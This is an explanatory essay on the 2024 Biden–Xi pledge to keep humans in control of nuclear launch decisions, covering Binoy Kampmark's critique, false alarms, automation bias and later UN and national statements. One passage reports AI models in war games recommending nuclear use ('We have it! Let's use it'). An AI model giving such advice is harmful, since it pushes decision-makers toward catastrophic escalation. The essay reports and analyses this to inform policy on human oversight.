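# Binoy Kampmark on the Biden–Xi pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

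## What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, and the talks that led to it

On 16 November 2024, the American president, Joe Biden, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima, Peru, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. It was their third meeting in person as presidents and their last, since Biden had two months left in office. They agreed that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The whole pledge is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which says that Biden and Xi affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Australian commentator Binoy Kampmark was among those who wrote about it.

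The presidents also stressed that both countries should carefully weigh the risks of military AI in general and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The pledge does not mention AI. Readers can tell that it concerns AI only because the White House placed it in a paragraph on that subject, after lines about AI safety and the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the leaders stressed human control "instead of AI".

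### The American and Chinese texts

Both governments published the pledge in readouts, which are summaries that each government writes of a meeting without needing the other side's approval. When both readouts include a point, an outsider can be fairly sure that both governments accept it.

China issued two accounts in English on the morning of 17 November. The main one, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is stamped 08:28. It has the nuclear sentence almost word for word, with "stressed" where the White House wrote "affirmed". It also includes the remarks on AI dialogue, the United Nations resolutions and international cooperation. It leaves out the American text's mention of the need to address the risks of AI systems and make them safer, and the entire sentence on military AI.

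Both appeared about three and a half hours later in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a ministry spokesperson offered as further context. The overview also used "affirmed" for the nuclear sentence, so the choice of verb matters little. The ministry did not explain why its two accounts differed. China therefore endorsed the military AI language, but only in a supplementary text.

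The two governments' accounts of the meeting differed widely on other subjects. The White House recorded Biden's complaints about Chinese cyberattacks and support for Russia's defence industry. The Chinese ministry recorded Xi's reply that no evidence supported the cyberattack charge, and gave most of its space to his seven lessons for the relationship and his four "red lines", the first of which was Taiwan. Because the accounts differed so much elsewhere, their near-identical sentences on nuclear weapons are good evidence that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand. When a reporter in Lima said to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the two sides had obviously negotiated it ahead of time, Sullivan did not dispute it.

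### What kind of commitment it was

Sullivan called the pledge the first statement of its kind by the United States and China when he briefed reporters after the meeting, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before, though the United States had done so more than once.

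When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he was not suggesting anyone "was imminently going to hand over the control of nuclear weapons" to AI, and that he saw no such risk in the near term. He was concerned about the longer term because two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI had been unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He presented the pledge as a simple principle that the two sides could build on.

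Asked whether "nuclear risk reduction" meant arms control, Sullivan distinguished the two. Arms control usually means agreed limits on weapons or their use, generally with some way to check compliance. Sullivan summarized it as how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He put the pledge under risk reduction, which covers the practices nuclear powers use to try to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He added that he was not predicting further steps. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry the agreement forward, he said, "No, obviously not."

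The pledge was a political commitment with no legal force. Nobody signed it, and the two governments did not issue it as a joint statement. Neither announced a timetable, a follow-up body or an inspection procedure. Compliance would be hard to check in any case. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control over one another's nuclear weapons. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they have no comparable way to check the software inside a command centre.

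The two governments also did not define their central term, "human control". It is the principle that a person, rather than a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but states have never agreed what it requires in practice. The related phrase "human in the loop" is more concrete. It means that a system cannot complete an action until a person approves it, but it does not specify how much the person must know or how long they must have to think. Almost a year after Lima, *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), still found limited clarity about both terms and about where individual states stood.

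### From the 2022 review to the talks of November 2023

Two years earlier, the U.S. Department of Defense had promised in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, to keep a person in the loop during "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

That promise is broader than the Lima pledge, which mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise also covers the information that reaches the president beforehand and the steps that carry out the order afterwards. Much of this work belongs to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, procedures and people that detect an attack, inform leaders and transmit launch orders. Software that sorts the warnings can shape what a president decides, but the Lima pledge doesn't mention it.

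In the same review, the department said it had long experience of strategic dialogue with Russia but had "made little progress with the PRC despite consistent U.S. efforts". On 6 November 2023, Sun Xiaobo, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, in Washington. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, described it as the first such meeting in nearly five years. The meeting produced no specific result and no date for another.

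The two sides had different aims. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risk. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists subjects including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states, export controls, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and outer space, but it does not list AI. A senior American official told Reuters the next day that the Chinese had given little detail about their own forces: "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them".

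Those forces were the main American worry. In October 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 operational warheads as of that May and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Defense Post (2023), which reported the estimate, put the American total at about 3,700. Kuramitsu gave roughly 3,800 for the United States and 4,500 for Russia. By either American figure, the United States had about seven times as many warheads as China, but only China's total was growing fast. These were estimates by outsiders, and the Chinese figure was a year and a half old when Biden and Xi met in Lima.

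Nine days after the Washington talks, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that officials would keep consulting on arms control and, as Sullivan later recalled, that the two countries would work together on AI safety and risk. The AI talks continued through the following year, but the arms control talks did not.

### How the arms control talks stopped

A State Department spokesperson told Hammer (2024) that China had declined a follow-on meeting and had given no substantive answer to American proposals. Hammer's report, *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*, appeared on 1 May 2024.

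The next day Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, held an online briefing for journalists in Asia. A reporter asked him about human decision-making at the speed of cyberattacks, and Dean answered by talking about nuclear weapons. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), and he noted that Britain and France had publicly joined the United States in that commitment. He then invited China and Russia to make a similar statement, which The Japan Times (2024) reported as a call on both countries to match the Western declarations. He hoped all five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would share the position. Six months later China made the statement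 with only the United States, and Russia did not take part.

In between, relations on nuclear matters got worse. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian confirmed that Beijing would "hold off" discussing a new round of arms control consultations. He said the United States had spoiled the political atmosphere by continuing to sell arms to Taiwan despite repeated Chinese protests, and that responsibility lay fully with Washington. He said China would keep talking only if the United States respected its "core interests" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

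Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, listed the sales. After the November talks, the American government announced packages of military electronics worth $300 million and $75 million. In June 2024 it added $300 million in parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April. These dates only partly fit Lin's explanation, because Beijing had already refused a second meeting by 1 May. The June packages cannot have caused that refusal, but the earlier packages and the April financing might have.

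State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller replied that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability". Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or expand its arsenal quickly, and governments that want it usually talk to each other about their forces. By then, Russia had stopped implementing New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Analysts cited in Reuters' *China says it has halted arms control talks with US over Taiwan* (2024) thought China was joining Russia in refusing to talk to the United States about curbing a nuclear arms race.

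### Seoul, Washington and the change by November

China's next refusal concerned AI directly. On 9 and 10 September 2024, representatives of more than 90 states met in Seoul for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). According to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), 61 states supported the closing document, the Blueprint for Action. *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee, 2024) reports that China was among roughly 30 states that sent representatives but did not back the document, and that it had endorsed a more modest text at the first summit, in The Hague, in 2023.

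AFP's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), makes the refusal sound narrower than it was. The Blueprint, reproduced in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is a non-binding document of twenty paragraphs. It covers subjects from legal reviews of weapons to data governance, and only part of one paragraph concerns nuclear weapons, so a government could have objected to almost anything in it.

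Meanwhile, the United States was writing the principle into its own rules. On 24 October 2024, the White House (2024) issued National Security Memorandum 25, which set out how American security agencies should use AI and included laying the groundwork for responsible international governance of AI among its aims. A framework issued with the memorandum, which applies to American agencies and places no obligation on China, prohibits certain uses of AI. PBS News' *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* reported that these include any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons.

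Three weeks later, in Lima, Xi accepted the sentence. A reporter reminded Sullivan of Seoul and asked whether and how Beijing's stance had changed. Sullivan said he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. When another reporter pressed him, he replied: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, wording taken almost unchanged from the 2022 American review. The Lima sentence leaves this wording out. China may have objected in September to its breadth, to its American origin, or to another part of the Blueprint, but it is not clear from the public record which. In November, the United States obtained China's agreement to a shorter text than the one it had adopted for itself, with no mention of the warning systems that inform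 a president or the systems that carry out the order.

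## Kampmark's judgement of the pledge

Binoy Kampmark was a Commonwealth Scholar at Selwyn College, Cambridge, and lectures at RMIT University, according to his biographical note at the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2022). He also writes for On Line Opinion, an Australian journal of social and political debate. Searches did not find what he wrote about the Lima pledge in 2024, so this section covers only his wider view of human control, in two essays from September and October 2026. The first is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, and the second is about the Pentagon's adoption of commercial AI.

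### Human control "thinned"

In *Autonomous weapons and killer robots*, Kampmark (2026) starts from a joint appeal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people. He also quotes Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross, who asked how anyone could limit a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict.

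Kampmark's response is weary. "These are not remarkable warnings," he writes. The UN and the Red Cross had already asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition had been campaigning since its public launch in 2013. He calls some of the coalition's aims "fairly airy stuff" and thinks it has made little progress recently. Common Dreams quotes Guterres and Spoljaric as speaking with "even greater urgency" than three years earlier, because the gap between what weapons can do and what the law restrains had widened.

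Kampmark blames the lack of progress on the armed forces, which in his view have an unshakeable faith in their machines. He writes that human control is being "increasingly thinned in favour of the uncritical human consumer of data". A person may still approve each attack, but no longer questions what the screen shows.

His main example is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system. Such software sorts information or proposes options for a person who formally decides. Citing +972 Magazine, he writes that the Israeli military used Lavender in the first weeks of the Gaza war to generate 37,000 individual targets, rated by their links to armed groups. He also mentions The Gospel, which produces target lists, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks where people are before a strike. He concludes that the military showed "misplaced optimism, and laziness" in deferring to such systems.

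Lavender suits his argument because people still formally made the decisions. But the figure of 37,000 measures what the software produced. To show that officers had become uncritical, he would need to say how long they spent on each name, how often they rejected one, or how many names were wrong, and his passage on Lavender includes none of this. It is reasonable to infer that careful review of every name was unlikely with a list that long, drawn up that fast, but the figure alone does not prove it.

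His other example, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, fits less well. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of American citizens, and on 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Human Rights Watch saw the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development.

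That may prove right, but a department can refuse to let a supplier set limits and still require its own officers to approve every strike. The dispute was also about weapons that would attack without anyone's approval, whereas Kampmark's complaint is about people who approve without thinking. We can learn something from the dispute about who gets to set the rules for military AI, but little about how attentively anyone in the Pentagon uses it.

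### The October essay

A month later, in *Perilous surrender*, Kampmark (2026) wrote about the military's use of AI for ordinary desk work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that would offer commercial AI models to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and later added Grok and a military version of ChatGPT. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it "a giant step toward mass AI adoption". In a memorandum the following month, he asked for an "'AI-first' warfighting force". Kampmark calls the launch the start of "full-throated cognitive surrender".

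Most of his evidence here consists of official announcements, which show what Hegseth wanted and how many people would have access, but not whether users believe whatever the models generate. The military ChatGPT's search function is weak evidence that they don't, because it supplies detailed citations that a sceptical officer could check.

More troublingly, Kampmark reports that under its contracts with AI companies, the Pentagon expects them to help with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" and to advise on the dangers of future models. The Pentagon would therefore rely partly on these companies to understand the products it buys from them.

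The second essay also gives less weight to the Anthropic dispute. In September Kampmark thought the falling-out was serious, but by October he called it a "hiccup", and "a minor one in the scheme of things", because the Pentagon had kept adding other companies' models. He adds that Anthropic's efforts to overturn the ban have had "mixed results".

A nuclear launch differs greatly from the use of target lists in Gaza or chatbots in Pentagon offices. Officers working through thousands of names can fall into a routine, while a president would face a single decision of enormous consequence and probably treat it that way. But a president also depends on information that other people and machines have sorted. If nobody has questioned that information, a human will still have made the decision, as the Lima pledge requires, but the weakness Kampmark describes will remain. This is an extension of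 his argument, not his verdict on Lima.

### The case that the pledge was hard-won

The pledge's defenders, including Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, put more weight on how difficult it was to get China to agree to anything in this field. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), published by Asialink at the University of Melbourne, calls the pledge the two presidents' "first substantive joint statement" on the national-security risks of AI. "Joint" is generous, since each government published the sentence separately. Sullivan grants that the pledge may sound like easy diplomacy.

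Sullivan is defending his own administration's work, so his account needs support from elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* offers some, stating that the United States worked on the idea for a couple of years and that getting the same sentence into both readouts was a win, though not an agreement. That timing fits the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which ChinaTalk describes as the first official policy of its kind among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

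Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the groundwork back further, to five years of Track II talks, in which scholars and former officials meet without committing their governments. Brookings helped convene those talks, so it has an interest in seeing them as important.

The events of 2024 are better evidence than any of these recollections, and are probably the best argument for the pledge as diplomacy. China accepted the Lima sentence within months of suspending the arms control talks and staying out of the Seoul blueprint. On this one point, it joined Washington in a position that Moscow had not taken.

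A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the pledge achieved little. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* says it "only addressed low-hanging fruit", because fully autonomous nuclear systems are "not terribly likely" in the first place. National leaders have good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. Sullivan's remarks in Lima support the sceptic's view, since he said he saw no near-term risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

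The years of effort it took to negotiate the pledge show that Beijing was reluctant, but they don't show that the pledge changed what either country would have done. If it had value, it was more likely as reassurance. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the statement "helpful" because it reduced concerns that major nuclear powers might consider automating their launch decisions. Even mistaken fears of this kind could do damage, because a government that believes its rival has automated these decisions may feel pressure to speed up its own response. But the pledge could only reassure a government that believed it, and neither side offered the other any way to check.

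Chatham House wants the United States and China to go further and share their assessments of specific military systems, so that each could correct the other's assumptions.

### Two early reactions

Some outsiders hoped the pledge would lead to arms control. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, called it a "surprise agreement" and took it, in *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung*, as a clue that China might be ready for serious engagement on strategic arms. CEPA suggested this was because reckless talk of nuclear war, above all Vladimir Putin's, had shaken Beijing, but added that the incoming American administration would have to be up to the task. This was a lot to infer from one sentence about AI while the arms control talks were still suspended.

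The Center for AI Policy was more guarded in *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024), published five days after the meeting. It called the pledge a great achievement "at face value", but warned that it was not binding, that a formal agreement might never follow, and that Donald Trump's approach to foreign policy was unpredictable.

The same article gives a reason to want people in charge, which is that AI models tend to suggest using nuclear weapons in war games. One model wrote, "We have it! Let's use it". The Lima pledge would not stop a president from receiving such advice from AI.

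## What human control over a launch decision leaves open

Advice is only one way for AI to influence a decision to use nuclear weapons. Before a leader decides, sensors detect a possible attack, analysts assess whether it is real, and advisers present options. Afterward, officers send the order and carry it out. The Lima pledge covers only the leader's decision.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. Even the decision-making function includes assessment and consultation as well as the president's choice. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He welcomes the pledge as an important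 beginning, but thinks it overshadows the harder problem that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

### Ten minutes to decide

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. The table below divides that half-hour among the five steps. Governments keep their exact procedures secret, so apart from the flight time and the quick detection by satellite, the timings are only a plausible illustration. They are for a leader who wants the option to launch on warning, which means firing land-based missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them.

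| Step | Minutes after the enemy's launch | Where AI could enter | Covered by the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect a launch | 0–1 | Picking out a missile's heat from the background | No |
| Analysts assess the warning | 1–8 | Combining satellite and radar data and rating the threat | No |
| Advisers present options | 8–10 | Drawing up strike plans and estimating casualties | No |
| The leader decides | 10–20 | Answering the leader's questions | Yes, but only the choice itself |
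| Officers send and carry out the order | 20–30 | Routing messages and updating targets | No |

On these assumptions, the leader has ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that he had six. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which would leave the leader almost no time unless everyone else worked much faster.

The deadline comes from the policy of launching on warning, not from AI. A country that is confident its submarines would survive an attack can wait to retaliate, and Shanahan notes that in some crises leaders may have days or weeks. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), adds that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would have less reason to launch on a warning that might be false. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silos, but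 he thinks nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering the forces it would support.

### How a wrong assessment could decide the outcome

Suppose that five minutes into this timeline, a program combining the sensor data wrongly reports a large attack with high confidence. The analysts have about three minutes to find the mistake. If they don't, the advisers will prepare options for answering an attack. The leader may then hear the same conclusion from several people and think they reached it independently, when they all relied on the same program. If the leader orders a launch, a human will have made the decision and nobody will have broken the pledge.

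Lin imagines a more extreme case, in which machines do everything from processing the radar data to recommending a response. A human would still technically be in the loop, he writes, but would have only the information the AI supplied. He also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to defer too readily to a computer's conclusions. Kampmark describes much the same weakness when he complains of "thinned" human control.

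High confidence can also mislead because real nuclear attacks are rare. A hypothetical warning system might never miss an attack and give a false alarm on one day in 100,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, false alarms will be ten times as common as real ones, and an alarm will have about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 10,000, the same alarm will be about 91 per cent likely to be genuine. These numbers are invented, but the chance that a real alarm is genuine also depends heavily on world events that the sensors cannot detect.

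### The false alarms of 1983 and 1979

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he said afterwards that he had been far from certain. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missiles.

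Petrov was assessing a warning and had no authority to launch anything, so the Lima pledge would not require a human in his job. A government could replace everyone in his position with software and still leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans.

Petrov's case does not prove that a person will always do better than a machine. A machine made the original mistake, but another officer might have believed it, and a better program might have registered that the radar showed nothing. An alarm from Petrov would not necessarily have led to war either, since his superiors could still have rejected it.

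Lin's example from November 1979 is harder for a machine. A training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. A realistic tape supplies all the data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI combining that data would almost certainly have reported an attack. American officers caught the error by checking with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. An AI connected directly to those stations might have caught it too, but only if its designers had foreseen that the main data could be a recording.

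### The case for AI in warning and advice

AI could also make false alarms less likely. Early-warning systems are already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. The Federation of American Scientists argues that faster processing of satellite and radar signals could give decision-makers more time. In the timeline above, cutting the assessment from seven minutes to two would give the leader fifteen minutes instead of ten.

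That is a real gain, but it would leave analysts in Petrov's position two minutes to doubt the machine instead of seven. It would be safer to let the software finish in two minutes and give the analysts some of the time saved to check its work.

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, argues by contrast in his New Paradigms Forum essay that a well-designed decision-support system could work out new nuclear options for the president and estimate how many civilians each would kill. He thinks the list of prepared options is quite limited and that staff would struggle to produce new ones within minutes, so a president who wanted to spare certain targets might get little help from them. Ford concedes that a president using such a system might still decide less well than with days to think and many advisers, but after a warning of nuclear attack he would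 probably have neither.

It is fair to compare AI with the help a president would actually get. But better options would only help the president decide how to respond, not determine whether the attack was real. A president given a detailed set of strike plans might also more easily forget to ask whether it was.

Ford also sees a danger that people under pressure may cede their judgement to the computer. He cites reports that an operator using the American targeting system Project Maven could approve up to 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He says he cannot judge from outside whether such systems make people careless or better at targeting.

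### An easy promise, with exceptions

Ford called the pledge "low-hanging fruit", an easy promise for leaders to make. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that governments will probably keep humans in charge of launch decisions, and that AI is more likely to cause nuclear war by encouraging arms races, miscalculation and decisions at machine speed.

Two of Ford's own examples make the promise look less empty. One is Perimeter, a Soviet system that he believes Russia still operates. As he describes it, Perimeter would launch the remaining Soviet missiles if its sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and it lost contact with the General Staff. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre (2024), writing in War on the Rocks, say that it would instead pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer. A human would then still make the decision, but few people would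 choose such a junior officer to make it. The Lima sentence does not specify which human must be in control.

The other example is a nuclear war that has already begun. Each side might then try to destroy the other's remaining weapons as fast as possible, and Ford thinks there may be "some logic" in letting AI run that campaign by itself. He admits that this would hardly be consistent with the pledge. So the pledge rules out a use of AI that an experienced official can imagine a government wanting, although few governments would worry about breaching it in the middle of a nuclear war.

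### Better wording and the problem of checking

Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". He admits that nobody has precisely defined "meaningful" or "appropriate", but thinks the words at least draw attention to what the people involved should be doing. A leader who can only accept or reject a machine's conclusion has a narrow kind of control that is difficult to call meaningful.

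Russia objects to this approach. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that in December 2024 Moscow opposed using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. The objection has merit, though it also suits a government that prefers to regulate itself. Lin's phrases set a stricter standard for governments than "human control" does, but they are not much more exact. A usable rule would have to specify tasks, such as requiring analysts to confirm every warning with a second type of sensor before it reaches the leader.

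Even a precise rule would be hard to enforce. Lin argues that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". On-site inspectors could not tell what a computer does without viewing the code running on it, and a determined government could disguise that code fairly easily. He therefore puts more hope in limits that countries impose on themselves. He suggests starting with uses where mistakes have small consequences and people have time to review the results, such as predicting when a missile part will need replacing.

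### AI outside nuclear command

A country could keep AI out of its nuclear command and still let it influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan points to intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and ordinary planning software, all of which help inform nuclear commanders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and many more systems outside NC3 feed into them. An analyst might use a chatbot to draft an assessment that later informs a nuclear plan, and commanders could then rely on AI without knowing it.

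Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Six months later, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted by Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. The commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, which does not directly contradict Shanahan's statement but is the use of AI that Shanahan worries about.

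By September 2026 Shanahan was more worried. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions, rather than from giving it authority over the weapons. He thinks the newest models add a danger he calls "epistemic capture", which he considers worse than automation bias.

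Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that much of the danger lies in human psychology. They say current AI could amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. If they are right, more accurate software would not be enough, because even correct information can be more than a leader can absorb in ten minutes.

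AI could also make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. Ford is more concerned about this than about AI in nuclear command. A program choosing targets for a conventional campaign might recommend bombing an enemy headquarters that also controls nuclear weapons. The enemy could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, or fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it used them at once. People on both sides would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but AI would have helped cause the crisis that forced the decision.

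### Proposals for making control operational

In *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, Darryl Scarborough argues that security agreements must turn the broad political principle of human control into operational safeguards. The Arms Control Association printed Shanahan's September remarks in the same issue.

In July, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, had already suggested automated "firebreaks" that stop command systems from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. He also suggested keeping warning software physically disconnected from launch authority. These measures would protect the last step, when officers carry out an order, and prevent software from starting a war by itself. They would not help if the software misled a president who then gave the order.

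Kimball would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, which would keep it out of much of the advice a president receives. Ford, by contrast, wants AI to help choose targets. Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt retaliation would do more to relieve the shortage of time than any rule about software, because leaders who did not plan to launch on warning could wait until they knew whether warheads had landed.

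In his 2025 article, Shanahan calls for American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president would then know which conclusions to question, but Shanahan also warns that there may be no time to ask in a real crisis. Analysts would therefore need to do most of the questioning beforehand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out safety reviews that take account of AI, and analysts could do this questioning during those reviews.

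In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes reducing the problem of verification by having military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors check their practices. Lin's objection still applies, since foreign auditors would need to see code that no nuclear power is likely to show them. Domestic auditors could have better access. They could not reassure a rival, but they might find a fault before it produced a false warning.

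## What became of the pledge in 2025 and 2026

Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima meeting. Sullivan had no assurance that Donald Trump would keep the pledge, and the new administration's early policy documents left this unclear. The administration's AI Action Plan focuses on winning a technological race and does not discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, omits military uses.

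Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani compared the two plans in an October 2025 commentary for RSIS, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. They found both countries opaque about AI in NC3, and said the reason could be inattention or a wish to keep a strategic advantage. Trump had also decided to skip the Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which Biden's officials had made their broader promise in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani thought further steps on the pledge were unlikely in the short term. They wrote that even if both governments kept to it, expecting them to limit AI in the rest of nuclear command would be unrealistic.

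### New statements from the nuclear powers

Both governments said more over the following months. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential "that human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control. The white paper covers more weapons than the Lima sentence. But "ultimate responsibility" may require less than control, because a commander can be responsible for a decision that software largely made.

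The Trump administration made a more specific commitment in May 2026, in its national report to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy. The commitment is the best evidence that the principle survived the change of president, because Trump's officials did not have to repeat a promise made under Biden.

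But they took their wording from the 2022 review rather than the Lima pledge. Congress had also written a version of the principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The United States would probably have held this position in 2026 even if Biden and Xi had never discussed it.

Russia took no part in the Lima pledge, but it stated in its report to the 2026 conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has also backed the principle. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have therefore made a statement of this kind. The Arms Control Association calls the result a "broad but loose consensus",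 and noted in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were holding no talks on how to implement it.

### The General Assembly vote

The most direct use of the pledge came at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a Mexican proposal on AI in nuclear command systems as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the preamble, member states took note of the American and Chinese affirmation of 16 November 2024, quoted its central words and urged other governments to make "similar explicit declarations".

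The Assembly then passed a nonbinding resolution that asked for much more than Biden and Xi had promised. It called for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would put this into effect, and to rule out systems that can initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves.

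The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against, so China, which was not among the nine, abstained. Neither the United States nor China, whose pledge the Assembly had quoted, supported the resolution.

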